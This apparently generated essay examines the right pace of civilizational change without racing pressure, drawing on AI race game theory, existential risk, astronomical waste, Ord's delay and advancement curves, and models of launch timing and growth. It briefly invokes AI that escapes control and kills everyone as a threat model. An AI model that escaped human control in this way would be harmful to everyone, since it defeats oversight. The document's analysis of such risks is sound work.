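# How fast a civilization should change when it no longer has to race

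## The question and the terms it needs

The pace of civilizational change is how fast a society acquires new technologies and revises its morals, laws and institutions. Competition often sets that pace. Racing pressure is the incentive a state or company has to move faster than it would otherwise choose because it fears a rival may get there first. Without that pressure, people who can act together still have to decide how fast they should change. The answer depends partly on facts about risk and growth and partly on ethical judgments about how much the living, the unborn and the distant future matter.

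Suppose that only three governments can build a certain machine. If it works, it will cure most diseases and make everyone much richer. If it fails, it may kill everyone. The governments have signed an agreement, and inspectors in every laboratory would detect any breach long before the offender could profit from it, so none of them gains by hurrying. Their treaty lacks only a launch date. One delegation proposes next spring. Another proposes forty years from now, when the engineers will know more. The third wants a list of conditions instead of a date. Since none of them can justify a date by the need to keep up with the others, they have to consider what people would gain and lose by waiting, and which people those would be.

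At Davos in January 2026, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies are racing to build AI, agreed that a slightly slower pace might be good. Amodei said he was not slowing down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to The AI Daily Brief. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly.

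### How a race sets the pace

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of racing pressure. Each team picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and more safety makes it slower. The fastest team wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster). When µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half if there are two teams and one fifth if there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. When enmity is 0, every team chooses full safety.

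A two-player version shows the trap more plainly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every domain, or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that hits both sides. Take two evenly matched states that are fairly sure the technology is possible. Let a safe win count as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a catastrophe as −1. The model's formula then gives these average payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

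| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A does better by racing than by pausing, whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). B is in the same position, so both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A worse catastrophe changes the game. If it counts as −4, racing against a state that pauses yields only 0.20, so a state that trusts its rival to pause would rather pause too. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (−0.18 against −0.31). This is a trust dilemma, and with these numbers each side will pause if it thinks the other is more than about 31 per cent likely to pause. Researchers disagree about which of the two games fits the real contest over AI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the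 first in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, while Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue for the second in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman also show how a frightened state can still decide to build. A government may see a 10 per cent chance that its own machine will escape control and kill everyone. It will still go ahead if it sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival will build one should it pause, and counts being at the rival's mercy as equally bad.

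If there is no rivalry and neither state minds who wins, both pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues, however mild the catastrophe. They do so only because waiting has no downside in the model. Nobody dies while the two states wait, no other danger builds up, and the prize stays the same size. Armstrong and colleagues likewise treat precaution as a disadvantage only because it loses ground to a rival. Without a rival, the best amount of precaution is the maximum, whether that takes a year or a thousand years. Neither model would help the delegates decide which date to write in the blank in their treaty.

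A race does not always push both sides past the speed they would jointly choose. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careful players can expect 59 points each, and two hasty players 68 each if nothing goes wrong. Two players who could make a binding agreement would therefore still choose haste, unless it carried more than about a 13 per cent chance of losing everything. Coordination lets the players pick the better outcome, which may be the fast one or the slow one depending on the size of the risk and the reward.

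### Four meanings of "slowing down"

People who call for a slower pace may want quite different things, and an argument for one can give no support to another.

The simplest case is a one-off delay. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value humanity is achieving at each moment as a curve over time. A delay shifts the rest of the curve later by a fixed amount. With a ten-year delay, what would have happened in 2050 happens in 2060, and what would have happened in 2950 happens in 2960. Ord calls the opposite shift an advancement.

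A slow-down in the strict sense is a lasting cut in the rate of change. A civilization that changes 1 per cent more slowly needs about 101 years for what would have taken 100, and about 1,010 for what would have taken 1,000, so it falls further and further behind the course it would have followed. Many policies that sound like slow-downs are delays, which make everything afterwards late by a fixed amount. If a civilization spends ten years at half speed and then returns to its normal rate, everything afterwards happens five years late.

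A civilization can also change the order in which things arrive without changing its overall speed, which is called differential progress. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would lead to a different world if it came before many countries had intercontinental missiles than if it came after. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, describes the aim as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

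Finally, a society might halt only the steps it could not reverse and let everything else continue. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a scenario, in which a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy meanwhile roughly doubles every year, which would be by far the fastest growth in history. For this kind of halt to work, someone has to identify the irreversible steps in advance, and it is often unclear which they are until afterwards.

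All four differ from permanent renunciation, which is a decision never to have the thing at all. Renunciation may sometimes be justified. Nielsen imagines a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface (he thinks it implausible) and observes that the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to it. But many proposals that opponents call renunciation are not permanent. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, calls for a prohibition that would end once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban of unlimited duration on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A conditional ban will still be permanent in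 practice, however, if its conditions are never met.

### Risk, and whose interests count

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilization. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

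State risk accumulates for as long as a civilization stays in a given condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. A state risk of 1 in 1,000 each year comes to nearly 1 in 10 over a century. Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, comes from taking a particular step, and a civilization runs it once. Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, is a small-scale example. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. Waiting longer would not have made the test more dangerous, and better physics might have made it less so. State risk is therefore a reason to leave the present condition soon, while transition risk is a reason to delay only if people use the time to make the step safer.

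The usual tool for weighing transition risk against state risk is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, ruin is worth 0, and launching today carries a 10 per cent transition risk. The expected value of launching today is then 90. Suppose also that ten years of research would halve the transition risk to 5 per cent. If the state risk in the meantime is 0.2 per cent a year, waiting has an expected value of about 93 and is the better choice. If it is 1 per cent a year, the expected value of waiting falls to about 86, and launching today is better. These numbers are invented, but the real dispute has much the same form, and most of the disagreement is over the size of the transition risk now, the size of the transition risk after more research, and the yearly state risk.

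The 100 also involves an ethical question. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. If the future could be very long and very populous, it contains nearly all the value at stake, and three extra points of safety can justify a long delay. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how a choice affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Never being born is then no loss, but someone who dies of cancer in the ninth year of a ten-year delay loses what the machine might have given them. Two delegates could therefore agree on every probability in the example and still propose different dates for the treaty. Ord's curve can represent both the total view and some person-affecting views, so it cannot be used to choose between the two.

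### Technological and moral change

Ord lists scientific, technological, societal and moral progress among the kinds that might advance unevenly, and mentions Carl Sagan's suggestion that humanity endangers itself because its technology has outstripped its wisdom. If Sagan was right, delaying everything by ten years would achieve very little, because the wisdom to handle each new technology would be delayed too. It would help to hold back technology while moral and political understanding kept growing, or grew faster. So an argument for slower technology can also be an argument for faster moral change.

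Technological and moral change also differ in whom delay harms. Delaying a medicine harms the sick, while delaying a moral reform harms the people whom the existing morality treats badly, and they may have no say in the timing. But a moral mistake can be harder to correct than a faulty machine, because the people who would need to notice it may by then judge by the mistaken values. The right speed for technological change therefore doesn't settle the right speed for moral change, though these differences don't show whether moral change should be fast or slow.

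### The assumption of coordination

The question assumes a coordinated world, one whose main actors can agree on a pace and keep to it, whether by treaty, shared institutions or a single government. This lets us consider which pace is desirable apart from the pace rivals force on each other. Even in such a world, coordination carries risks, because inspectors who can prove that a state is keeping its promise may also learn things that weaken its defences. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this the main obstacle to arms control.

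Enforcing a slowdown also gets harder and riskier over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on *AI 2040*, gives three reasons. First, agreements break down. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Second, the effects of cheating accumulate. Inspectors might miss about 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, and a state that hid them could perhaps reach a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Third, technology gets cheaper, until a project that once needed a data centre the size of a city fits in a university laboratory. Policing it would then take measures that look authoritarian, and a power strong enough to impose them would itself be a danger. The commentary concludes that the parties should get what they want from such a deal within a decade or two. That estimate is for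 AI chips and two governments that distrust each other, and a slowdown could last longer if the technology were harder to hide or there were more trust in the world. But a delegate who asks for forty years also has to take into account forty years of inspections.

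## What a year of delay costs

The delegate who asks for forty years also has to consider what the world would go without in the meantime. Some losses are familiar, such as people staying ill with diseases that a new medicine would have cured. Philosophers who take a very long view have added a much larger one, called astronomical waste. The stars are burning now and nobody is using their energy, so if civilization will one day spread through space, it loses some of that energy for every year it starts late. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate how large this loss is.

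### Counting the lives

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimates that it has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposes that a civilization with advanced nanotechnology builds a planet-sized computer at each star, powered by that star. By one estimate, each computer could perform 10⁴² operations a second, so the whole supercluster could perform 10¹³ × 10⁴² = 10⁵⁵.

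A typical estimate is that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating a person's surroundings would add little to this. Dividing 10⁵⁵ operations a second by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each of them lives for about a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost with every century of delay. A century contains about three billion seconds, so about 3 × 10²⁸ potential lives are lost each second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

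The first estimate takes its figure for computing power from an unpublished 2002 manuscript and assumes that simulated people would have experiences like ours. Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate that relies on neither the figure nor the assumption. It assumes that ten billion biological people could live around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and delay would lose about 30 trillion lives a second, or some four thousand times the present population of the Earth. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but this doesn't trouble Bostrom because his argument only requires both numbers to be huge.

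Although nobody dies when a potential person never comes to exist, it is a loss on the total view if that person's life would have been worth living. Bostrom adds that one need not be a utilitarian to reach this conclusion. Someone who values friendship, knowledge or beauty as well as happiness will reach it too, so long as these goods add up across people and matter equally whenever they occur.

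### Why Bostrom puts safety first

On these numbers, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost anything else a person could attempt. Bostrom still concludes that people should put safety before speed, because humanity would lose its whole future in space to an existential catastrophe and only the beginning of it to delay. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and says that a standard utilitarian should make such cuts "priority number one, two, three and four".

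He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce the same value every year for a billion years. Starting a year late then loses a billionth of the total, and starting 10 million years late loses 1 per cent. Raising the chance of getting there from 98 to 99 per cent gains about 1 per cent, which would make up for a delay of roughly 10 million years. The break-even delay is longer if the galaxies last several billion years. It is also longer if survival is in doubt, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity dies out anyway. If the chance of survival is 50 per cent, one more percentage point is worth a delay of nearly 20 million years.

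For the delegates with their machine, forty years of waiting would waste 40 billionths of the future, or one part in 25 million. If the engineers could use the time to reduce the danger by more than one chance in 25 million, the waste would be worth accepting. But other dangers build up in the meantime, so this doesn't yet show that the delegates should wait. A state risk of one in a thousand per year loses a million times as much expected value as a year of astronomical waste. Bostrom's calculation therefore removes one reason for haste, but the delegates still have to weigh transition risk against state risk.

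### Galaxies moving out of reach

By waiting, humanity would lose galaxies as well as starlight. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent today could reach some galaxies that one sent next year could not. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that the region we can still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks, proportionally, three times as fast as its radius, so the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as one part in 5 billion. This amounts to about three galaxies a year. A separate calculation in *A Map of the Universe* found that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is within Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³.

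| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group |

Each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, but Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the loss should be judged as a share of everything within reach. A year's delay makes up for the loss if it improves the speed of the ships, the chance of launching them or the quality of the civilization they carry by one part in 5 billion. Faster ships could be worth a very long wait, because a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at nearly the full speed. Each fleet loses about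 the same share of its territory for every year of delay.

Ord's figures also suggest that Bostrom's calculation overstates how much is lost by waiting. The calculation counts a year's unused starlight as a year's value lost. But stars give off less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light over their lifetimes, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. A civilization that could tap such sources would have a stock of fuel to use when it liked, so the starlight it had missed would hardly matter. Its main loss from delay would be the galaxies that recede beyond its reach. It would take 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 50 million years instead of 10 million.

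All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements fit that assumption but don't rule out the alternatives. If the density grew, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilization might have far less time. If the density fell quickly enough, the expansion would stop accelerating and no galaxy would move permanently out of reach.

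### What the sum takes for granted

Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay only if humanity's future will last at least a billion years once it gets through the present dangers. If it will last only a thousand, the same reduction is worth ten years of delay, and the delegate who wants forty is asking too much. If existential risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last a thousand years on average, however long the stars burned and however many galaxies remained within reach. Bostrom's ranking therefore depends on the risk eventually falling to a very low level and staying there. One reason it might, according to Ord, is that a disaster is less likely to destroy independent settlements around many stars than a civilization on one planet. Someone who expects the risk to stay high should give more weight to what humanity can enjoy soon.

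The sum also assumes that each extra happy life adds as much value as the last. Many people doubt that a galaxy full of happy people is billions of times better than a planet full of them. Suppose that extra happy lives add less and less, so that total value approaches a ceiling. A delay would then lose almost no value, because a long future would get close to the ceiling anyway, while extinction would still lose all the value between the present total and the ceiling. A ceiling therefore weakens the case for settling space quickly more than it weakens the case for safety. But it also makes the future less valuable relative to the present, which makes it harder to justify a delay that lets living people die of curable diseases.

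*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) raises a further difficulty for this view. Even people who think there is a limit to how good things can be seldom think there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If one happy solar system is near the upper limit of goodness, a chance of more than one in 10²² that the cosmos will be filled with suffering is enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. On such a view, there would be no reason to hurry into space and little reason to protect the chance of getting there.

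Bostrom's conclusion depends on two more assumptions. He counts a distant life as equal to a present one. He says his conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, but even a small yearly discount, applied for millions of years, would reduce the value of the distant future to almost nothing. He also assumes that the supercluster is empty. He limits his estimate to that region partly because the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled it first. If others would fill the space we left and live as well as we would have, then on the total view our delay wastes nothing. But if their lives would be worse than ours, delay loses more value, and humanity is again under pressure to race, against rivals who cannot sign its treaty.

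People who hold a person-affecting view have no reason to regret the 10³⁸ missing lives, and Bostrom thinks they should put more weight on speed for the sake of people already alive.

### Futures between the best and the worst

In Bostrom's calculation, humanity either settles the supercluster and achieves everything, or fails and achieves nothing. He later turned this picture into a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that altruists should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule. They argue that it would be sound if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, an assumption they call Dichotomy, but they think many futures lie in between.

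MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian streak would make civilization 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. MacAskill and Assadi split this change into a gain of 1 from the better chance of survival and a loss of 5 from the different life afterwards. Someone following Maxipok would count only the gain and so choose the government.

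A power strong enough to enforce a slowdown could do similar harm. If that harm to the future outweighed the protection gained from delay, the world would do better to go faster and accept some extra risk. But the same reasoning can favour delay. Suppose ten years of debate about how to share out space or treat digital minds made every later year 1 per cent better. On Bostrom's billion-year assumption, that improvement would be worth as much as settling space 10 million years earlier, even if it did nothing to prevent extinction.

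MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for dichotomy. The first, which Bostrom has suggested, is that any sufficiently good civilization would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. They answer that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or take pains never to learn it. The second is that value might have a ceiling, so most surviving civilizations could be near the top. This requires a ceiling low enough for most futures to reach but high enough that we are not already close to it, and they see little reason to expect it to fall in that range. The third is that the best use of matter and energy might be a thousand times better than ordinary uses, so any civilization that failed to find it would be nearly worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this. But they point out that even if it is true, rival groups might divide the galaxies between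 them, and if those who knew the best use held a third of the resources, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

That last point is hard for defenders of Dichotomy to answer, because it doesn't depend on any theory of what is valuable. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same case, accepted the point but called it an exception. The commenter argued that most permanent arrangements that kept humanity from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of what it could have had, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. If so, Maxipok already covers most of what worries MacAskill and Assadi. It would still give the wrong answer about their world government, where the permanent loss is 5 per cent.

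### Moving the whole curve

Most people who want faster progress observe that life has become longer, freer and more prosperous, and infer that reaching each stage of improvement sooner would be better. Ord tests this inference with his curve of value over time, where the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Whether reaching each stage sooner increases that area depends on what happens at the end of the curve.

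Take a future that lasts only four years. Humanity achieves a value of 1 in the first year, 4 in the second, 7 in the third and 10 in the fourth, and the value would stay at 10 if the future lasted longer. Now suppose everything happens one year earlier.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 22 |
| One year earlier, end date fixed | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 31 |
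| One year earlier, end moves too | 4 | 7 | 10 | none | 21 |

If the end date is fixed, humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains an extra year worth 10, so it is better off by 9. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity skips the year worth 1 without gaining another, so it is worse off by 1. The values 4, 7 and 10 appear in every row and cancel out, which keeps the general formulas simple. With a fixed end date, an advancement gains about (final value − present value) × the length of the shift. If the end moves too, it loses about present value × the length of the shift. These approximations are good as long as value changes little over the length of the shift. A delay has the opposite effect, so delaying by one year loses 9 if the end date is fixed and gains 1 if the end moves.

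Both kinds of ending are plausible. The date when the Sun burns out does not depend on how quickly people invent things, and neither does the date of an unstoppable asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption. But faster progress would bring forward a war fought with weapons that progress had made possible, and it may also bring forward the exhaustion of resources or a slow decline under accumulated bureaucracy. Past rises in living standards are consistent with either kind of ending, so they cannot show that advancing all progress is good. Ord suspects that economists have overlooked the problem because their models let progress continue for ever. Every year can then have the higher value of the year after it, with no last year in which the loss appears, which he finds "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi scheme".

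Astronomical waste is a case with a fixed end, since the stars will burn out at the same time whether or not anyone uses them. Bostrom's ranking also follows from Ord's formula. The gain from an advancement depends on how good the future becomes, but not on how long it lasts. Suppose humanity has a million years left, with an average value of 10 a year, for a total of 10 million. Arriving a year early adds 9, but only if the end date is fixed. Improving humanity's chance of surviving the present dangers by one in a million adds 10, and seems much easier to achieve.

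Advancing progress can be good even in the losing case, because the skipped year might have been a dangerous one. The formulas leave this out because they compare futures whose course is already settled. Suppose that a year is worth 1, the rest of the future is worth 10,000, and the present condition carries a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Skipping a year of that condition gains 10 in expected value and loses 1, so the advancement is good even if the end comes earlier. This holds only if the danger disappears when humanity leaves that condition, as some economic models of growth and risk imply.

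The effect of a permanent speed-up grows with the length of the period it covers. Suppose the value of each year would rise steadily from 1 to 10 over a thousand years, averaging 5.5, and that progress becomes 1 per cent faster for good. Humanity then reaches 10 in about 990 years. If humanity's end date is fixed, ten years worth 10 each replace ten years worth 5.5 on average, a gain of about 45. If humanity ends when it reaches 10, it loses ten years of average value, or about 55. Over ten thousand years both numbers would be ten times as large. A slow-down of the same size would roughly turn the gain into a loss and the loss into a gain.

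The effect of a speed-up depends on the shape of the curve, unlike that of an advancement. If humanity reached a value of 10 early and stayed there, its average value would be close to its final value. A speed-up with a fixed end date would then gain very little, and one that brought the end closer would lose nearly 100.

True speed-ups are probably rare, however. If a discovery would have come later anyway, making it now is an advancement, because it only brings the benefits forward. Ord thinks this is probably true of farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution would ever have happened if it had not happened when it did.

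### How advocates of progress reply

Ord does not say which kind of ending is likelier. But in his example, a one-year advancement gains 9 or loses 1, so it gains 4 on average if the two endings are equally likely. It is worthwhile unless the chance that the end moves is above 90 per cent. The better the future is compared with the present, the higher that chance must be before an advancement looks bad.

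An online essay, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, recommends a similar bet for a different reason. It argues that if humanity destroys itself, it will probably do so early, while it is badly governed and confined to one planet. Most of the value therefore lies in futures that last until something outside human control ends them, and people should choose faster progress because it is best for those futures. The essay adds that the bet would fail if self-inflicted endings were 15 times as likely as the other futures and those other futures were only ten times as valuable, because most of the expected value would then lie in the futures that faster progress would shorten.

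The essay also mentions a more serious problem, that hurrying may make a self-inflicted ending more likely. In the million-year future worth 10 million, an extra risk of just one in 2.5 million would cancel the average gain of 4. So the bet is safe only for progress that adds practically no existential risk or reduces it.

Jason Crawford, a writer in the progress movement, doubts that such sums are worth doing. The movement wants to protect and accelerate scientific and economic progress. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, he describes a common view in the movement, that nobody has any idea what the distant future holds or can influence it in a controlled way. But leaving the distant future out of the sum can change the result. In the example where the end moves, the first three years each improve by 3 and the fourth loses 10,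 so anyone who ignores the fourth year as too far off to know about will see only improvement. Clara Collier, who argues with Crawford in the exchange, says that most warnings about AI concern the next few years or decades, about which people can say something useful.

Crawford also thinks progress is more fragile than his opponents assume. He argues that through most of history, periods of invention were short and then died out, and that the past fifty years show signs of another slowdown. If he is right, a society that eases off for a year may see progress stall rather than arrive a year later. Ord accepts that his analysis doesn't address this possibility. It compares a future with the same future arriving slightly earlier, and progress could be far better than stasis even if it brings humanity's end closer. For the delegates, this means a planned delay needs some assurance that work will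 resume afterward.

In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, a forum post, Crawford compares humanity to people in a car. Everyone agrees that the trip is good and that faster would be better if there were no risk of a crash. Those who worry about existential risk want better steering before the car accelerates, while the progress movement thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to fix that first. Crawford accepts that societies can steer through differential progress. But he complains to Collier that people praise this idea in general far more often than they work out what it requires in a particular field, and that without that detail it becomes a demand to slow everything.

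Ord is also open to steering, but he points out that it offers little reassurance to someone who wants progress of every kind. If advancing everything does harm but advancing some parts does good, then advancing the rest must do more harm than advancing everything. He suspects that the harmful parts would include much scientific, technological and economic progress, and that it might be better to advance moral and institutional progress instead.

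The economist Tyler Cowen, who argues for faster growth, thinks people have to choose between growth and safety less often than philosophers suppose. In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019), he says that good institutions improve both, and that improving them would resolve most of the cases that matter in practice. He concedes that growth and safety will sometimes conflict and offers no solution for those cases.

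## Whether moving faster raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

Growth and safety do conflict for the delegates choosing a launch date. If they care only about humanity surviving, they can find the best date with a short calculation.

### When to take a dangerous step

Let *h* be the background hazard, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe while the machine stays off. Let *p* be the risk that the machine kills everyone when the governments launch it. This risk starts at *p*₀, and research reduces it at a steady rate *k*, so after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*kt*). If a successful launch ends the background hazard, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

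e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)).

For people who have survived so far, another year of waiting adds about *kp* to the chance of success, because the launch becomes safer. It also subtracts about *h*(1 − *p*), because something else may destroy humanity first. The governments should wait as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *k*),

and that is the moment to launch.

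Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the risk from launching today is 20 per cent, and research cuts that launch risk by 5 per cent a year. The governments should launch when the launch risk has fallen to 0.1/5.1, or about 2 per cent, which takes about 46 years. Waiting that long gives humanity a 93.6 per cent chance of survival, compared with 80 per cent if they launch today. Missing the best date by a decade or so matters little. The chance is 92.7 per cent if they wait thirty years, 93.5 per cent if they wait the forty years the delegate wanted, and 93.2 per cent if they wait sixty. Launching after only ten years gives 87 per cent.

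The answer is much more sensitive to the numbers that go into it. Each row below changes one of them.

| | Risk at launch | Wait | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.0% | 46 years | 94% |
| Background hazard 1% a year | 16.7% | 4 years | 80% |
| Background hazard 0.01% a year | 0.2% | 92 years | 99% |
| Research cuts risk by 1% a year | 9.1% | 79 years | 84% |
| Research cuts risk by 20% a year | 0.5% | 18 years | 98% |
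| Risk today 5% | 2.0% | 19 years | 96% |
| Risk today 50% | 2.0% | 65 years | 92% |

Today's risk affects when the governments should launch, but not how low the risk should be when they do. Halving today's risk brings the launch forward by about 14 years. Faster research can lengthen or shorten the wait. If research cuts the risk by less than about 0.4 per cent a year, waiting achieves too little and the governments should launch at once. The wait is longest, at about 80 years, when research cuts the risk by a little over 1 per cent a year, and it gets shorter again as research speeds up. The background hazard matters most. Two delegates who agreed about everything else would propose dates more than forty years apart if one put the hazard at 0.1 per cent and the other at 1 per cent.

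Bostrom credits Binder with a minimal model of this kind in 2021. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of improvement in the chance of a safe launch equals the background hazard. This is the same condition, because that rate is *kp*/(1 − *p*). The condition doesn't require the risk to fall along any particular curve. If the background hazard never drops below some positive level, waiting forever makes ruin certain, so at some point even a very dangerous launch is better than none.

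A government that feared its rivals would use its own yearly chance of destruction as *h*. If that chance were 1 per cent, the government would launch at a risk of 17 per cent, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 2 per cent.

The calculation counts only survival, so it leaves out people who die of ordinary diseases during the wait, whom Bostrom's 2026 model includes. It also assumes the machine would end the whole background hazard. If the machine would end only half of it, only that half counts against waiting.

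### Passing through danger quickly

In this example, research continues while the machine stays off, but slowing down all technology would slow the research too. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that a general slowdown usually makes an existential catastrophe more likely. The paper examines how likely humanity is to destroy itself, whereas Ord's comparison of fixed and moving end dates took humanity's course as settled.

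Their simplest model contains only state risk, with a yearly hazard that depends on the level of technology. Humanity passes through every level in order, so each level adds its yearly hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose that sixty years of technological progress carry a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, after which the world is safe. Humanity has a 74 per cent chance of getting through. At double speed, the dangerous period lasts thirty years and the chance rises to 86 per cent. If the world had been safer before this period, people would see the hazard rise sooner and might think the acceleration had been a mistake, even though it had halved the total hazard.

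Faster progress helps in this model only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and does so quickly enough for the total hazard over all time to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain sooner or later at any speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner correctly conclude that acceleration can't make it more probable. But acceleration may still bring the catastrophe closer, which gives someone who cares about how many good years humanity gets a reason to go slowly. They acknowledge a version of this later in the paper, where faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy.

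Much therefore depends on whether the hazard will fall. The view that it will, which Carl Sagan made famous, is often called the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will end if humanity survives. Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed needs this hypothesis too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without defending it much. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a high level of existential risk greatly reduces the value of mitigating it. For example, if the danger never ends and every century carries a one in five chance of extinction, eliminating this century's risk gains only one more century on average.

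### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the danger to pass. In their second model, new technology makes people richer and more able to destroy themselves. They can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. While people are poor, they badly need that consumption and have less of a future to protect, so they adopt dangerous technologies as they arrive and the hazard rises. Once they are rich, they would hardly miss it and have more to lose, so they spend heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economic idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

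The yearly hazard in the model is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. Here *A* is the level of technology, which is also the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share of it that they do consume. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly restraint lowers it. The result also depends on a number called γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If technology grows at rate *g* and a planner makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, the hazard in the long run falls each year by

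*g* × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).

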